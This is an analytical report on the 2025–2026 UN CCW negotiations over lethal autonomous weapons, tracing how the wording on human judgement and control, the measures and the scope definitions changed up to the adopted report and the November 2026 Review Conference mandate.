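Parties to the CCW first asked for talks on these weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles called for "human-machine interaction" rather than control, and the amount could vary with the operational context and the weapon. In 2023 the group added that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can strike and the duration and scope of its operation.

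Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024. His "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as the talks went on, came to describe the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In 2025 he raised the phrase's main ambiguity with delegations, asking whether the law always required people to exercise control while the weapon was selecting and engaging targets, or whether "context-appropriate" meant that in some situations they could exercise it earlier and less directly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the question. Sharkey and the military lawyers could both use the phrase, though they would answer the question differently.

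The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure such judgement and control through measures including five listed in the draft. When the group met again in March 2026, several states wanted binding language applying human judgement and control to a weapon's entire life cycle. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes views on the draft as sharply divergent. The chair turned the rolling text into a draft final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 7 July. Paragraph 36 of that report covers human judgement and control, with four measures instead of five.

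### Where the word "human" stands

In January Human Rights Watch told the group that how the text characterised control mattered more than which term it used. But on 1 September, the second day of the last session, it took up a point of wording, after the chair had suggested revisions to the July draft. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended that "human" be linked to both "judgment" and "control".

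The position of "human" matters because "control and human judgement" requires a person to judge but leaves open who or what must control. A device that shuts a munition down when it leaves its search area controls the munition, and Roff and Moyes had already accepted that another system might intervene in place of a person. A government could argue that a careful decision to launch, followed by automatic limits, satisfies the shorter wording. That argument is much harder to make when "human" comes before both nouns. The shorter wording also fits better with Washington's preference for "judgment".

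Human Rights Watch appears to have lost this point. On 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's mentions of "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript. The chair used the same word order the following week, when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither said "context-appropriate". Speech recognition makes errors and speakers shorten long phrases, so the missing adjective is weaker evidence than the word order, which both speakers used. Human Rights Watch still wrote of "human control and judgment" when it summarised the outcome, but it was paraphrasing.

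If the adjective has gone, governments can no longer point to an explicit permission to vary control with the context. But there is no minimum either, so an unqualified "control" may turn out stricter or looser in practice. The word "meaningful" was already absent. On 1 September campaigners and a German foundation held a side event at the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

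### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft covered systems that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves, and it stated that a system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. This settled part of the 2013 dispute, in which a British minister cited the setting of parameters as evidence of human control. A government can still argue that good parameters amount to enough control, but it cannot argue that they put the weapon outside the draft's scope.

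Before the adoption, the chair read two further understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. On this reading, the definition would presumably cover the Patriot in either of its two modes. It would not cover a targeting program that can only wait for approval, so it would exclude the 20-second approval discussed earlier unless the system could also fire by itself.

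The other understanding concerned a "specific group of targets". The definition excludes a weapon that strikes within a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. It covers a weapon if those people have chosen only a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it. It would exclude a munition sent against six tanks that a drone has been watching, but cover one sent to look for tanks in a district, or the one that searches the coast for radars.

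### The measures and the definitions they resemble

The measures in the December draft resemble some of the definitions. The first calls for states to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This is close to Ekelhof's account, in which many people share the work of an attack, but it adds a requirement that somebody make the legal assessment. The measure does not specify when the assessment must happen or how much it may cover, so a planner who assessed a month-long campaign could claim to have met it. Article 36 wants a new judgement for each attack, and Roff and Moyes want somebody at the tactical level to make it.

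**Limits on the operation** are similar to those of the ICRC and of Boulanin and colleagues. The people responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of strikes it can make on its own. The draft gives no figures, so any number would count as a limit.

A commander launching the radar munition that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours could truthfully report that she had restricted it to one type of target, one area, one afternoon and, say, three strikes. The other half of the measure, which requires that she can adequately anticipate the effects, might still stop the launch, because she does not know that a civilian airfield has a radar that matches the target profile. The draft therefore raises the same question as the military lawyers'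 definition, namely what she ought to have found out.

**No change of mission without a person** is the measure with the clearest target. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The draft mentions real-time machine learning as one way this might happen. Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 had both asked for something similar. The measure also protects part of the philosophers' tracking condition, because it keeps the weapon tied to the reasons its commander had at launch. It does not help when those reasons change and no one can update the weapon. In the 3 September revision, the chair chose the qualifier "material" because he found terms like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, but an engineer may find it no easier to test for a material change.

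The wording on deactivation shows most clearly which side prevailed. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", the draft does not require the live link that Kwik's sources disputed, and a munition that nobody can contact complies if it switches itself off at the end of its run. This is looser than the ICRC's rule and far from the Non-Aligned Movement's, but Sweden needed this wording for its artillery shells.

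A fifth measure would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". By July, paragraph 36 no longer limited them to military objects, and the ICRC thought this weakened the text.

None of the measures requires a person to choose or approve a target, so none matches Sharkey's definition. The December draft addresses his concern about hurried operators only in a separate provision, under which states should mitigate automation bias as far as possible. The draft came closer to the tracing condition, since states were to ensure that people in the chain of command understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and it repeated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. In September the chair softened the demand, so that states need only ensure that the weapon's effects *can* be understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition also allows this, since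 it is enough for somebody to be in a position to understand the system. Article 36 wants the actual user to understand it, so the softened wording would not satisfy its definition.

The measures in paragraph 36 remained in some form after the last night of negotiations. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and human judgement and lists relevant measures, and Türkiye's statement on 4 September refers to the measure on mission parameters.

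### What disappeared in the last week

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down". The adopted version does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law more widely. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but does not say which of them asked for which deletion.

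In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair explains why he removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in other hands.

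The same transcript shows that the four technical qualities were deleted in roughly the last day and a half. They were still in the draft on the morning of 3 September, when the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in IHL or as having a shared meaning. He had kept them because they were important to many others, and had added an explanation of what they required. That same day, Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package, and Brazil called further dilution untenable. Both then let the report through without those terms, so their positions were less firm than they sounded. They may have thought a thinner text was better than none.

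This change reveals the most about whether there is a common core. Musco Eklund and Kwik had both found that predictability was part of the overlap, and the ICRC had told the group in August that the requirements on testing and predictability were essential to making human control meaningful. Scholars agreed on predictability, but governments that would be bound, or at least embarrassed, by it did not. Some of the substance may remain. Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and Türkiye still listed that paragraph among the mandatory ones on 4 September. Such a rule requires a commander to foresee the results of her attack, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the machine itself is predictable.

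Dropping design and development removes an explicit basis for control at the stage where most of the Pentagon directive's duties apply. The loss is partial, because the chair still described measures for various stages of the weapon's life cycle, and Türkiye's statement shows that legal reviews stayed in.

The December draft required the chain of command to give "due regard" to ethical considerations. That requirement is gone, which leaves the philosophers and Amoroso and Tamburrini with less to build on. The remaining text is about compliance with law, so it doesn't support those who want human control because they think a machine should not decide to kill.

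### The readings that governments put on record

Türkiye gave the fullest interpretation shortly before the adoption and asked for it to go into the record. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement do not establish legal standards beyond existing IHL, and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Hardly anyone reads them that way, and of the positions compared earlier, only the Non-Aligned Movement's comes close. Türkiye's second point rejected the most extreme version of the demand for human control but did not address the moderate versions.

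Türkiye's other points have more effect. It reads "must" in the report as a reminder of duties each state already has, and it noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also does not accept that the wording reflects customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. This weakens Article 36's case, which rests on that protocol. The United States is not a party either. Both countries accept that they must distinguish civilians from soldiers, but neither has ratified the treaty that a campaigner would cite to argue that each attack requires a fresh human judgement.

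Türkiye also read the measure on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection is controversial because a drone with permission to defend itself might fire at whatever tracks it with a radar, even if its commander never considered it a target. If states accept Türkiye's reading, a broad authorisation at launch could remove much of what the measure requires.

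Russia spoke the following week. It accepted that human control is an important element in complying with IHL, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. On this view, all governments use the same phrase but each decides what it requires. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought these weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria, speaking soon afterwards, wanted legal clarity and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It said that people must always remain in control, that a few delegations had brought changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations. It accepted the report because it wanted the elements to become the basis for a treaty.

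Others said less about what the text meant. The United Kingdom stressed preserving the consensus, and had predicted on 3 September that the text would lead to further discussion among lawyers and engineers. During the last session, Greece said that it preferred the initial wording and wanted the weapons to remain subject to human judgement and control, according to a UN transcript. The ICRC had called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, while asking for additions such as a ban on weapons that target people. The adopted report included none of these additions and contained less than the July draft.

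The consensus is real but depends partly on a lack of detail. The Dutch foreign minister, quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), announced that 128 states, the full membership of the CCW, had reached it. Consensus means only that none of them objected. Russia and Austria could both accept a requirement of control because each expects to be able to define it, and the report gives nobody the authority to tell either state that its definition is wrong.

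### The vote in New York and the Review Conference

Support for a treaty had nevertheless been growing. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, or 55% of all parties to the convention. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, with 163 states in favour. The CCW, unlike the General Assembly, cannot act by majority, so the vote could not compel it to act.

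The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met there from 16 to 20 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the GGE's elements. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites The Guardian's report that Russia drew out the talks to resist stronger limits. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were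 open to a protocol.

The delegates finished in the early hours of 21 November. They gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The options could include a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states can regulate.

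The resistance to binding rules casts some doubt on the claim that the agreed words add nothing to existing law, because a government that believed this claim would risk little by signing a treaty containing them. It may refuse for other reasons, such as keeping its options open for weapons that nobody has built yet. But it may also expect other states, or a court, to read "control" more strictly than it does, and a treaty would give them better grounds to do so.

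Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for rules on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, pointed out that the technology was already on battlefields. The experts have until 2028 and must again decide by consensus.
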